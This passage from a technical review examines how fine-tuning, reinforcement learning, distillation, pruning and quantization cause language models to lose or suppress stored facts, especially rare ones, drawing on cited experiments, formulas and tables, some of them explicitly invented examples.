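To check for this, Sok and colleagues also gave four of the models wrong first tokens that fit the answer type and to which the model assigned about the same probability as the correct one. The models continued the correct start more confidently on 60–67% of questions, where chance would give 50%. This is evidence of some stored knowledge across the whole set, but it is too weak to show whether a model has stored the answer to any single question.

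### Reversing apparent forgetting

Other tests try to undo the effect of further training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) as showing that a different prompt can restore abilities a model seems to have lost. If rewording a question brings the answer back, and the new wording contains no clue, the parameters must still support that answer.

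Brief retraining can also restore answers. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

The team then retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Copies taken after the 150 steps answered nearly 100% of the second half correctly, and copies taken at the end of training on the new people answered 96%. The retraining did not include those answers, so it could not have taught them. The model had stopped applying its knowledge to the old questions but still had nearly all of it, which Zheng and colleagues call *spurious forgetting*.

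Palit and colleagues restored facts without retraining on old material. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on new facts until it stopped recalling many real facts it had known. They then removed the largest component of the change that fine-tuning had made to each parameter matrix. The model could again recall most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

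They attribute this to the new facts pushing the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. This shift makes the model favour the new answers but leaves the differences between the old facts almost intact. Smaller changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and do erase knowledge.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar delay with an artificial grammar. After they removed half the rules from the training text, small models soon stopped using those rules in their own output. The models could still interpret the missing rules when the rules appeared in a text, and lost that ability only after many times more training. Recovery is therefore more likely after a short round of fine-tuning than a long one.

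### What recovery proves

If the help supplied the answer, recovering it does not show that the model had stored the fact. Retraining on the lost questions supplies their answers, so Zheng and colleagues tested on the half they had not used for retraining. A useful control is to apply the same help to similar facts the model never learned. If those answers improve as much, the help is teaching the model or making guessing easier.

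Recovering an answer shows that the model retains the fact, but failing to recover it is evidence, not proof, that the fact is lost. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000 attempts yet ranked it above every wrong candidate.

None of the retraining and editing experiments compared rare facts with common ones. Zheng and colleagues' model had learned its invented facts almost perfectly, and Palit and colleagues tracked only facts that OLMo 2 already answered correctly. A model may learn a fact less firmly from a few documents and lose it sooner, so the 96% recovery rate is probably too high for a rare domain.

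### Diagnosing one lost answer

One example question is which gene causes Kufor-Rakeb syndrome, a very rare inherited form of parkinsonism. The answer is ATP13A2, also called PARK9. In the invented results below, each model version gets 20 attempts at each test.

| Test | Old version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, exact match | 18 | 3 |
| Same answers, read by a specialist | 19 | 6 |
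| Best guess required | 19 | 7 |
| Thinking switched on | 19 | 16 |
| Source passage supplied | 20 | 18 |

The specialist finds that three of the new version's rejected answers were "PARK9", which the grader wrongly marked as incorrect, so grading errors caused a small part of the fall. Five more were refusals, but the new version gets only one more answer right when it is required to guess, so caution explains little. The remaining nine named the wrong gene. The new version usually answers correctly when it can think first or is given the passage, so it probably still stores the fact but has become worse at recalling it.

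Finally, to check whether the new version could be guessing from the passage, the evaluator gives it similar passages about genes that researchers linked to diseases only after its training data ends. If it names those genes in only 1 of 20 attempts, guessing cannot explain its score of 18. If the new version had scored 2 with the passage and 2 with thinking, while the old version still scored 19 or 20, the most likely explanation would have been that the new version had lost the fact itself.

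Some of these distinctions matter to a doctor using the model. A doctor who reads "PARK9" has lost nothing, and one who reads "I don't know" can look the gene up. But if the model gives the wrong gene, it makes no difference to the doctor whether the right one is still stored in the parameters.

The developer needs to know why the model fails to produce a fact, because each cause has a different remedy. A format failure calls for a better grader or clearer instructions, and excessive caution calls for a change to how post-training rewards refusals. For a recall failure, the developer can try further post-training on questions from the same field. If the model has lost the fact, training on other questions will not restore it, so the developer has to train the model on text that contains the fact or let it look the fact up.

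## Loss through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

When a developer fine-tunes a model, every training step changes parameters that also support older knowledge. Let *g* be the gradient for a new example, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the model's error on that example fastest. Training moves the parameters a small distance the opposite way, by −*ηg*, where *η* is the learning rate. If *h* is the gradient for an old fact, the step changes the error on that fact by about

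−*η*(*g* · *h*)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product *g* · *h* is positive and the model also gets better at the old fact, but if they point in opposing directions, it gets worse at it. In pretraining, the old fact may come up again and later steps repair the damage, but fine-tuning data may never mention it.

### Does rare knowledge go first?

In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, recall of familiar people collapsed early in fine-tuning on new people, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Fine-tuning on part of the original data caused no such collapse. New examples can do harm even when they contain no errors. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple linear model, that correct demonstrations can disturb earlier predictions if training also fits the style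 of the answers.

A model can also lose knowledge because it has little capacity left to store anything new. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Forgetting in Language Models* that current designs can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They trained small models on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter was nearly full and lost some of its English. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on only about 40 tokens per parameter, so it probably has spare capacity. Small models built to run cheaply can be trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter and may have no spare capacity.

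It is mostly an assumption that models lose rare facts first. Badhe and colleagues assert that instruction and preference training suppress rare details. This is plausible, but fine-tuning experiments mostly track facts that models know well. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), for example, measures forgetting only on facts the model knew reliably beforehand. It leaves out the less certain facts, which are needed to test the assumption.

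The best argument that fine-tuning loses rare facts more readily than common ones is that the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer is probably smaller for rare facts. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the best wrong answer 5% for a common fact, but 40% and 35% for a rare one. If fine-tuning doubles the odds of the wrong answer relative to the right one, the wrong answer becomes the more likely of the two only for the rare fact. Sheng and Lu found that updates tend to lose the answers the old model was less confident about, which supports this argument indirectly. A direct test would fine-tune one model and compare how often it loses facts of different known frequencies.

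### Stage by stage through released models

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 models with the checkpoints they came from. They used 12 benchmarks with about 100 subdomains, which they sorted into nine groups. The table shows some of their results. Each cell gives the percentage of answers lost, followed by the percentage gained, out of all questions in that group and after the chance adjustment.

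| Training and resulting model | All groups | Culture | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 / 6.2 | 10.9 / 10.0 | 6.0 / 5.4 | 7.4 / 3.2 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 / 6.3 | 17.8 / 6.9 | 9.8 / 9.9 | 7.5 / 4.3 |
| Instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 / 11.4 | 25.3 / 3.9 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
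| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 / 8.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| Reasoning training of a base model, QwQ 32B | 5.4 / 10.3 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 13.2 / 9.0 | 1.5 / 22.5 |
| Reasoning training on little data, s1.1 32B | 3.9 / 6.2 | 7.5 / 4.6 | 2.3 / 11.3 | 3.2 / 9.4 |
| Reasoning training on much data, OpenThinker2 32B | 2.9 / 5.3 | 7.6 / 2.9 | 2.8 / 3.8 | 1.0 / 10.1 |
| Reasoning training on much code, Nemotron 14B | 14.9 / 5.8 | 20.9 / 5.2 | 11.5 / 3.2 | 13.3 / 10.7 |

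Continued pretraining specializes a general model by training it on a large body of text from one field. The four Qwen code models lost 6% to 8% of answers, fairly evenly across the groups, and gained slightly fewer. The mathematics model did worse, especially in the liberal arts, where it lost 20.0% and gained 1.6%.

After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests, Llama 3.1's gains exceeded its losses by 0.6 points overall, but in culture its losses exceeded its gains by 21.4 points.

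Reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long solutions, brought the largest gains when it started from a base model. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 gained 35.0% in mathematics and 28.9% in logic, but lost 29.0% in culture. Gains and losses were both small when developers started from an instruction-tuned model and used little data.

Results varied widely with large datasets. OpenThinker2, trained on a mix of subjects, lost few answers, while models trained only on code lost many. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the differences. They think INTELLECT-2 barely changed from its starting point, so its 1.3% loss and 1.4% gain roughly indicate how much noise remains after the adjustment. Their highest figure, a 28.8% loss for OpenMath2, appears to use the base Llama model as its starting point, so it isn't comparable with the others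 in its category.

#### How far to trust the culture and knowledge figures

The tests cover less than their group names suggest. "Culture" consists of two small tests, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films. "Knowledge" includes general facts, but also counting objects and understanding short stories. Neither group samples rare domains.

Prompting may account for part of the losses. Harmon and colleagues gave base models worked examples but gave instruction-tuned models only instructions, so the two differed in prompt as well as training. Where both versions got the same kind of prompt, culture losses were often smaller, though OpenThinker3 7B still lost 16.4%.

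Some models also knew an answer but gave it in the wrong form. The Nemotron code models often put the answer inside Python code, and others replied with a number when the test required a letter. Luo and colleagues found that fine-tuning suppresses behaviour long before it erodes the underlying knowledge, so even a correctly scored loss may be only a failure of recall.

#### Model size and overall severity

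Larger models generally lost less, but in Qwen2.5's instruction tuning this did not hold for culture and knowledge. From the 3-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion-parameter one, overall loss fell from 8.5% to 6.7%, while culture loss rose from 11.7% to 15.2% and knowledge loss from 6.8% to 15.3%. Larger models knew more to begin with, so they had more to lose. But even as a share of what the model had known, only the overall loss fell, from 17% to 9%. Culture loss stayed at about 20%, and knowledge loss rose from 14% to 22%.

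Harmon and colleagues conclude that training in stages does not automatically erode pretrained knowledge, though at least six of the ten earlier studies they list reported high forgetting. They think the results differ because researchers usually study forgetting by training a model on a sequence of separate tasks, which is not how developers build models. Their conclusion seems right for exam subjects, which dominate their benchmarks. Released models have also passed their developers' own checks, so an ordinary company's fine-tuning run could easily do more damage.

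### Damage outside the tests of knowledge

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal and medical data mixed with general examples. They tested the models on 28 benchmarks covering what each model can do, how it responds by default and how reliably it follows instructions. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 16.4% lower on multilingual tests, relative to its original scores.

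Multilingual ability was among the most vulnerable areas. Fine-tuning on demonstrations lowered Llama's multilingual scores by up to 29.4%, while Gemma's hardly changed. Model size made no consistent difference. One of the two multilingual benchmarks is made up of school math problems, so the drop may reflect a weaker ability to work in the tested languages more than a loss of facts. Gemma's largest change was in refusals, as it complied with incomplete requests 54.9% less often after fine-tuning on demonstrations.

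Thede and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. With matched data, it lowered scores by 2.7% on average, while training on demonstrations lowered them by 12.7%. Applying it after training on demonstrations restored some of what the model had lost.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers that someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning usually trains it on answers it generated itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two by training dozens of versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, with different settings, on one of three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, accuracy on six other benchmarks stayed nearly level. Supervised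 fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but reduced accuracy on the other benchmarks, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

They looked for a quantity that would predict the losses and settled on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new models:

KL = Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

Here *p*(*y*) and *q*(*y*) are the probabilities that the old and new models give to answer *y*, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if nothing has changed. The researchers averaged it over prompts from the new task, so the calculation needs no old test questions. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this average explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, a curve based on the average explained 71%.

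Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less drift because it mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives. Suppose a model correctly calls the gene for a rare disease either "ATP13A2" or "PARK9". Reinforcement learning can reward both names, while demonstrations that always use one train the model to drop the other. In a further test, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers but never penalised wrong ones preserved old abilities about as well, which suggests that the benefit comes from using the model's own answers rather than from the penalties.

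A later paper, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), also found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task. But the model learned the new task more slowly with reinforcement learning, and KL divergence alone did not fully predict the forgetting.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the apparent disadvantage of supervised fine-tuning comes from badly chosen settings. On a tool-use task, lowering the learning rate and the number of examples per step lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on old tasks. On chemistry questions, choosing settings by the chemistry score alone raised that score by 2.2 points but lowered performance on other tasks by a further 7.1 points.

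Tuning did not remove the difference everywhere. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see the demonstration guides the model's own attempts. When they trained on bar exam questions, the model lost 9.9 points on old tasks with supervised fine-tuning and 5.4 with self-distillation. Training on a model's own answers therefore seems to cause less forgetting when the settings are poor, and sometimes even when they are good. Harmon and colleagues found that both kinds of training had similar effects in released reasoning models, which also suggests that the choice of method matters less than *RL's Razor* implies.

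Joshi and colleagues measured most of the losses in tasks where the model writes an answer, such as programming. Multiple-choice scores, including MMLU, fell much less. Fine-tuning may mainly disrupt how a model produces answers, which would explain the difference, but the two kinds of test also cover different abilities. Joshi and colleagues' selection method relies on the average score across nine broad abilities, which could hide the loss of a small subject.

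### Can developers predict the losses?

A developer who knew in advance which answers a model would lose could protect them. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) looked for patterns in what image classifiers forget, using retinal scans and photographs of birds. They recorded which training images a model got right after each pass through the data, and fitted a rate of forgetting to each image. These rates correlated at 0.37 to 0.59 between repeated runs. A model's error on an image early in one run also predicted that image's rate of forgetting in another run, with a correlation of 0.29 to 0.43.

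The predictions were of little practical use. Daga and Ramu tried showing the model the vulnerable images more often, but this did not reliably improve on random sampling in any of 48 comparisons, although the experiment could not have detected differences smaller than about four points. The images they studied stayed in the training data throughout, so the results may not apply to old facts that a model no longer sees.

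Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training runs of language models, but neither the distance the parameters had moved nor the error on the new task distinguished harmful settings from safe ones. Checking only MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful requests worked better. It led to the same choice of settings as checking all nine abilities, because most of the nine rose and fell together. Nobody has shown that performance in rare domains rises and falls with them.

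### Mixing in old material

*Rehearsal*, also called replay, mixes old material into the new training data so that later training steps repair the damage. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fitted a formula that predicts the total amount of forgetting to within about 0.5% on average, but not which facts a model will forget. Models forgot most when the new data differed most from the pretraining data, and mixing in old data also helped most in those cases.

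A developer who fine-tunes someone else's model often has no access to its pretraining data, but can use the model to generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues prompted a small Llama model with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced text resembling its pretraining data. They then fine-tuned it to write code in a hardware-design language while penalising changes to its predictions on that text. The penalty almost eliminated the losses on three tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on another developer's pretraining data made forgetting worse, probably because the model had to learn that data too.

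Cho and colleagues propose a more directed version. Their own results show why a developer might want it: when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B for medicine, the model lost 3.56% of answers on other tests while its average accuracy barely moved. That figure is a raw count from two runs and isn't adjusted for chance. But three of the four tests compare the probabilities of listed answers, so random sampling can't explain most of the changes.

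Their remedy starts with a *Task Bank*, a list of abilities to protect, each with a short description and optional examples. Before fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the model writes questions and answers for the chosen entries, and the developer mixes these with the new data. Cho and colleagues tested it with a bank of four benchmarks while training Qwen3-4B to classify the stance of a text. Accuracy on four tests outside the bank changed as follows:

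| Rehearsal material | Average change on tests outside the bank, points |
|---|---|
| None | −4.34 |
| One old task | −3.99 |
| Real examples of four old tasks | +0.86 |
| The model's own examples of four old tasks | +1.07 |

Gains on the new task were almost the same in all four cases. Broad rehearsal can therefore protect abilities it does not directly cover. However, when rehearsal replaced 59 of the 256 questions in the medical experiment, the gain in medicine fell from 1.17 points to 0.49, while the worst loss on any outside test shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68.

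A small amount of rehearsal can prevent most forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on a series of tasks and rehearsed the earlier ones using the model's own answers. Without rehearsal, the hardest case had a forgetting score of −13.93, where zero means no loss. The score improved to −2.29 with a rehearsal budget of 1% and to −0.65 with 10%. Developers already use the technique. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that included some of its original post-training data and new examples written by the unmodified model.

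None of these experiments measured rare knowledge, and undirected rehearsal may do little to preserve it. If a model mentions a certain disease in one of every million documents it writes, a rehearsal set of 100,000 of those documents has only about a 10% chance of mentioning it. Rehearsing other medical text might help, as rehearsal did on the tests outside the Task Bank. A safer approach is to add real documents from the rare domain and test on facts that those documents don't contain.

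### Merging the old and new models

Merging needs no old data. In its simplest form, a developer averages the parameters from before and after training:

*θ* = *αθ*ₒₗ𝒹 + (1 − *α*)*θ*ₙₑ𝓌

where *α* is the weight on the old model. Harmon and colleagues tried this and a similar method on three models with seven billion parameters. OpenThinker improved slightly overall. Qwen2.5-Coder got worse even with a small share of the old parameters, and a merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words without reaching an answer. They suggest that the old and new parameters may have been too far apart, or that merging works better with more than two models.

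Thede and colleagues got more orderly results with a different merging method, but they still found a trade-off. When they gave the old model more weight, the merged model forgot less but also kept less of its new legal skill. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts training to a small set of added parameters, showed the same pattern. Harmon and colleagues cite a more favourable result from Lin and colleagues (2024), who compared methods for limiting losses from training on human preferences and found that averaging gave the best balance. Merging may therefore suit some kinds of training better than others, and a developer would also have to test the merged model on the rare domain.

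## Loss through distillation, pruning and quantization

Fine-tuning changes what a model's parameters store, while distillation, pruning and quantization also reduce the model's capacity to store information. Developers accept this because smaller models cost less to run. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A 75% score on a graduate-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and within 18 months the cost had fallen to 0.04 cents. Cheaper chips, better software and smaller models probably each explain part of the fall. These estimates hold only the benchmark score fixed, so they include the full saving from a smaller model even if it knows fewer rare facts.

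### How many facts fit into a model

Picking one gene out of 20,000 takes about 14 bits, or yes-or-no answers (log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3). Marek and colleagues estimate that models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a billion-parameter model could hold 140 to 280 million such facts if it stored nothing else. If each of Orphanet's 6,172 rare diseases had a single causal gene, the whole list would take about 88,000 bits, or at most 44,000 parameters. Even a small model therefore has room for any one rare domain, but it may still lack the facts because everything else in the training text competes for the same space, and most of it comes up far more often.

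Reasoning probably needs less space than factual knowledge. The rule for addition covers all 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers, so a model that has learned the rule doesn't have to store the sums. No rule connects the name "Kufor-Rakeb syndrome" to the gene ATP13A2, so the model has to store that link separately. A small model can therefore match a large one in mathematics while recalling far fewer obscure facts. Li's finding that newer open models did no better on such facts than older ones of the same size fits this account. Many tasks need both reasoning and stored facts, though. A model can't reach a rare diagnosis by reasoning if it hasn't learned that the disease exists.

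### What a student learns from its teacher

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that actually comes next. Distillation usually adds the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. At a temperature of 1, the loss for one token is

*L* = (1 − *α*)(−ln *s*(*x*)) + *α* Σ *t*(*v*) ln(*t*(*v*)/*s*(*v*))

Here *x* is the actual next token, and *s* and *t* are the student's and the teacher's probabilities. The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary and is the KL divergence between teacher and student. The weight *α* runs from 0, which is plain training, to 1, where the student learns only from the teacher.

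In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation helps equally at every stage of training. The students were OLMo-2 models with 1 billion parameters, and the teachers were post-trained OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the pretraining experiments, the students started from random parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the mid-training experiments, they started from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on 60 billion more. Both experiments used the same data mix, so a difference between the stages can't come from the mix.

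In pretraining, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall over plain training. In mid-training, it still improved reasoning, but no distillation setting matched plain training on factual recall. A second model family, SmolLM2, showed the same pattern. The table gives averages over six reasoning tests and three tests of open factual questions, with *α* at 0.5 for ordinary distillation. "Switch" is the remedy He and colleagues propose.

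| Mid-training method | Recall after mid-training | Recall after post-training | Reasoning after mid-training | Reasoning after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 30.3 | 27.5 | 26.1 | 38.5 |
| Distillation, 7B teacher | 29.0 | 27.4 | 36.1 | 45.7 |
| Distillation, 13B teacher | 29.0 | 28.4 | 31.9 | 42.4 |
| Switch, 7B teacher | 29.3 | 28.2 | 44.7 | 50.6 |
| Switch, 13B teacher | 29.3 | 28.9 | 42.1 | 48.0 |

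The distilled students still learned facts, but more slowly than the plain one. The difference is only about one point, compared with a gain of up to ten in reasoning. Most of the difference comes from TriviaQA, a general trivia test, where plain training scored 56.7% and distillation from the 7B teacher scored 53.9%. On SimpleQA, the hardest of the three tests, the scores were 8.7% and 8.4%, too low to show much of a difference.

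### Why an uncertain teacher slows the learning of facts

He and colleagues trace the slowdown to how sure the teacher is of the next token. They measure this by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *t*(*v*) ln *t*(*v*)

Entropy is zero if the teacher gives one token all the probability, and 4.6 if it spreads the probability evenly over a hundred tokens. The teachers' entropy was lower on mathematics and instruction-following text than on general web pages. In every kind of text, their top prediction matched the actual token less often when entropy was higher.

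The researchers then sorted factual questions into fifths by the 7B teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer, and tracked which facts a student learned during plain pretraining. They counted a fact as learned if the student's top prediction matched the start of a correct answer. By the end of pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and 5% in the fifth where it was least certain. Most of the facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore those the teacher could help with least.

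On those facts the teacher's probabilities also weaken the lesson in the text itself. Plain training pushes up the score of the correct token with a strength of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the student's current probability for it. With distillation, the strength is

(1 − *α*)(1 − *s*) + *α*(*t* − *s*)

Suppose *α* is 0.5 and the student gives the correct token a 1% probability. If the teacher gives it 90%, the push is 95% as strong as in plain training. If the teacher also gives it only 1%, the second term is zero and the push is half as strong. He and colleagues found that the push was about half as strong on the facts where the teacher was least certain. The distilled students also fell furthest behind on those facts in mid-training.

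Teacher uncertainty is only a rough guide to rarity, because the next token is also hard to predict when a common fact can be phrased in several ways. The teachers had also all been post-trained, which may have made their predictions on raw web text less certain than those of a model that had only been pretrained.

The proposed remedy, *Switch Distillation*, trains the student on the teacher's probabilities only where the teacher is confident. It ranks the tokens in each batch by entropy, uses distillation for the 20% with the lowest entropy, and uses plain training for the rest. For the distilled tokens, it reverses the KL divergence, which trains the student to concentrate on the teacher's preferred continuation. The method gave the largest gains in reasoning and recovered a little of the factual recall. A variant that taught the student only the teacher's top prediction on the confident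 tokens raised recall to 30.6, slightly above plain training, but lowered reasoning from 44.7 to 38.3.

After post-training, the student of the 7B teacher matched the plainly trained model in recall, and the student of the 13B teacher surpassed it. This was partly because the plainly trained model dropped 2.8 points in post-training, while the student of the 7B teacher dropped 1.6. A developer who compared the models right after mid-training would have overestimated the damage from distillation. The three recall tests don't show whether the gap also closed for the rarest facts.

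### Keeping only the teacher's top predictions

Running a large teacher alongside the student takes a lot of compute, so some developers run the teacher once and save its probabilities. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and saving all their probabilities for a trillion training tokens would take 128 petabytes. Developers often save only the probabilities of the *K* most probable tokens at each position instead.

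*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens to a rare word when the developer saves only the teacher's most probable tokens. Suppose the correct next word is the name of an obscure gene, which the teacher ranks thirtieth with a probability of 1%. If the developer saves the top twelve tokens, the gene's target probability becomes zero. A student trained only on the saved probabilities then learns to give the gene a lower probability, even though it is the next word in the document. The student also becomes overconfident about the saved tokens.

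The experiment used a teacher with three billion parameters and a student with 300 million. The student reached a loss of 2.81 with plain training and 2.75 with distillation from the teacher's full probabilities (lower is better). The table shows the results of distillation with fewer saved tokens, chosen in two ways.

| Tokens saved per position | Loss with the most probable tokens | Loss with a random sample |
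|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.96 | 2.75 |
| 12 | 2.87 | 2.75 |
| About 25 | 2.82 | 2.75 |
| 57 | 2.79 | 2.74 |

With 25 or fewer of the top tokens, the student predicted text worse than it would have without a teacher. This did not always show in benchmark scores. A three-billion-parameter student trained on the top twelve tokens from an eight-billion-parameter teacher had a loss of 2.50 (a perplexity of 12.2), compared with 2.37 (10.7) when trained without a teacher. Yet its average score on a set of standard benchmarks was 56.6, a point higher than without a teacher.

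The random sample in the last column comes from the teacher's own distribution, so a token with a probability of 1% turns up in about 1% of draws. Over many positions, the student learns on average what it would from the full probabilities. But a rare fact may occur at only a few positions, and in 50 draws a 1% token has only about a 40% chance of appearing. Anshumann and colleagues also tried assigning all the leftover probability to the actual next word, which reached a loss of 2.77 with ten saved tokens. This may be safer for rare facts, because the correct word then always has some probability in the target. Their experiments don't show whether it is, because they measured only loss, calibration and general benchmarks.

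Even when a student trains on its teacher's full probabilities, it can inherit the teacher's bias against rare cases. Kim (2025), in *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher*, divided image classes into common, medium and rare groups. In one batch of unbalanced data, the teacher gave 44% of its total probability to the common group and 26% to the rare one. Kim shows that the distillation loss splits into two parts. One trains the student to match the teacher's total for each group, which passes on the bias. The other trains it to distinguish the classes within each group, but weights each group by the teacher's probability for it, so the rare group counts least. Correcting the group totals and weighting the groups equally improved accuracy on rare classes, and the student usually outperformed its teacher. Kim tested only image classification with 100 to 1,000 classes, which is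 much simpler than predicting text.

### Reporting what the student lost

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers wrongly treat a matching benchmark score as proof that the student has kept the teacher's abilities. Wang lists rare cases among the losses that such scores miss, along with calibration, safety and the ability to abstain. Wang proposes that every paper on distillation include a *Distillation Loss Statement* covering the intended use, the main score, the other abilities that matter for that use, how the developers tested them, and which losses they accept and why.

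As a hypothetical example, a developer releasing a small model for hospital doctors might report that this student model keeps 98% of its teacher's accuracy on medical exams but names ultra-rare diseases correctly in 5% of cases, compared with the teacher's 19%. The developer could then advise doctors to check rare diagnoses against a database.

Wang accepts the objections that distillation has always traded some ability for lower cost and that measuring every possible loss would be too expensive. The proposal therefore covers only the losses that matter in the intended use, and it sets no fixed threshold for how much loss is too much. Wang also notes that a difference from the teacher can be an improvement, as when the student stops making an error. The proposal can miss losses in rare domains, because a developer who never thought of a subject will not list it. It also compares the student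 with its teacher, while most users want a comparison with the version they used before, which may be a different model.

### Shrinking a finished model

Pruning and quantization start from a trained model and need little or no further training. Quantization often reduces each parameter from 16 bits to 4, which cuts the number of possible values from about 65,000 to 16. Pruning sets chosen parameters to zero or removes entire layers. To decide which parameters to preserve, many methods run the model on a sample of *calibration text*, usually ordinary web pages. A parameter that matters only for a rare subject may have almost no effect on that sample, which leaves the method no basis for preserving it.

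The capacity estimates indicate roughly where losses should become unavoidable. A file with 4 bits per parameter can hold everything in a model that stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but a file with 2.6 bits per parameter cannot if the model was nearly full.

Early evidence from image recognition suggested that compression harms rare cases most. According to *Saying, Not Knowing*, Hooker and colleagues (2019) and a 2020 follow-up found that pruned and quantized models had about the same overall accuracy as the originals but behaved quite differently on a small, underrepresented set of images. If language models followed the same pattern, compression would remove rare facts before common ones.

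### When common facts lose the larger share

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) tested that prediction on three open models with eight or nine billion parameters, using 11 pruning and quantization methods. It divided the PopQA questions into three equal groups by the popularity of their subject and measured each group's *retention rate*, which is accuracy after compression divided by accuracy before it.

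Retention rates and percentage points can point opposite ways, as these invented figures show.

| Invented case | Common facts correct | Rare facts correct | Points lost, common and rare | Retention rate, common and rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% to 48% | 10% to 6% | 12 and 4 | 80% and 60% |
| B | 60% to 42% | 10% to 9% | 18 and 1 | 70% and 90% |

In case A, common facts lose three times as many points as rare facts, but rare facts lose twice as large a share of their original score. Compression therefore appears to hurt mainly common knowledge when the loss is measured in points, but mainly rare knowledge when it is measured by retention rate. In case B, common facts lose more on both measures.

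The results on PopQA looked like case B. Rare facts had the higher retention rate in 104 of 105 combinations of model, method and strength. With the usual 4-bit methods, each group's retention rate was within 5.3 points of the overall rate. Pruning a fixed number of parameters from every small block produced much larger differences, with rare facts 23 to 40 points above the overall rate. Common facts still had the highest accuracy in nearly every model that remained usable.

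Low starting accuracy could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose 5 points of accuracy in each group come from easy guesses that survive compression, and compression removes 30% of everything else. Accuracy on common facts then falls from 60% to 43.5%, a retention rate of 72.5%. Accuracy on rare facts falls from 10% to 8.5%, a retention rate of 85%. Both groups have lost the same share of real knowledge, but the rare facts seem to have held up better.

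Wu and colleagues' middle group helps to test this explanation because, like the rare group, it started about 30 points below the common group. When the team removed 5% of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B, the model lost 19.1% of its correct answers in the rare group but 38% to 40% in the middle and common groups. Low starting accuracy alone therefore can't explain why the rare group lost a smaller share.

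Guessing could still matter if a larger share of the questions about the rarest subjects are guessable, like PopQA's questions about countries, because the model could easily still guess those correctly after compression. That larger share would also explain why the rare group scored about as well as the middle one before compression. Comparing retention rates within each type of question would show whether this happened.

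On Head-to-Tail, which draws on different sources, compressed models retained a larger share of rare facts than of common ones in only 82 of the 105 combinations. The evidence contradicts the claim that compression generally removes rare facts first, but the results vary too much between tests to establish that it generally removes common facts first.

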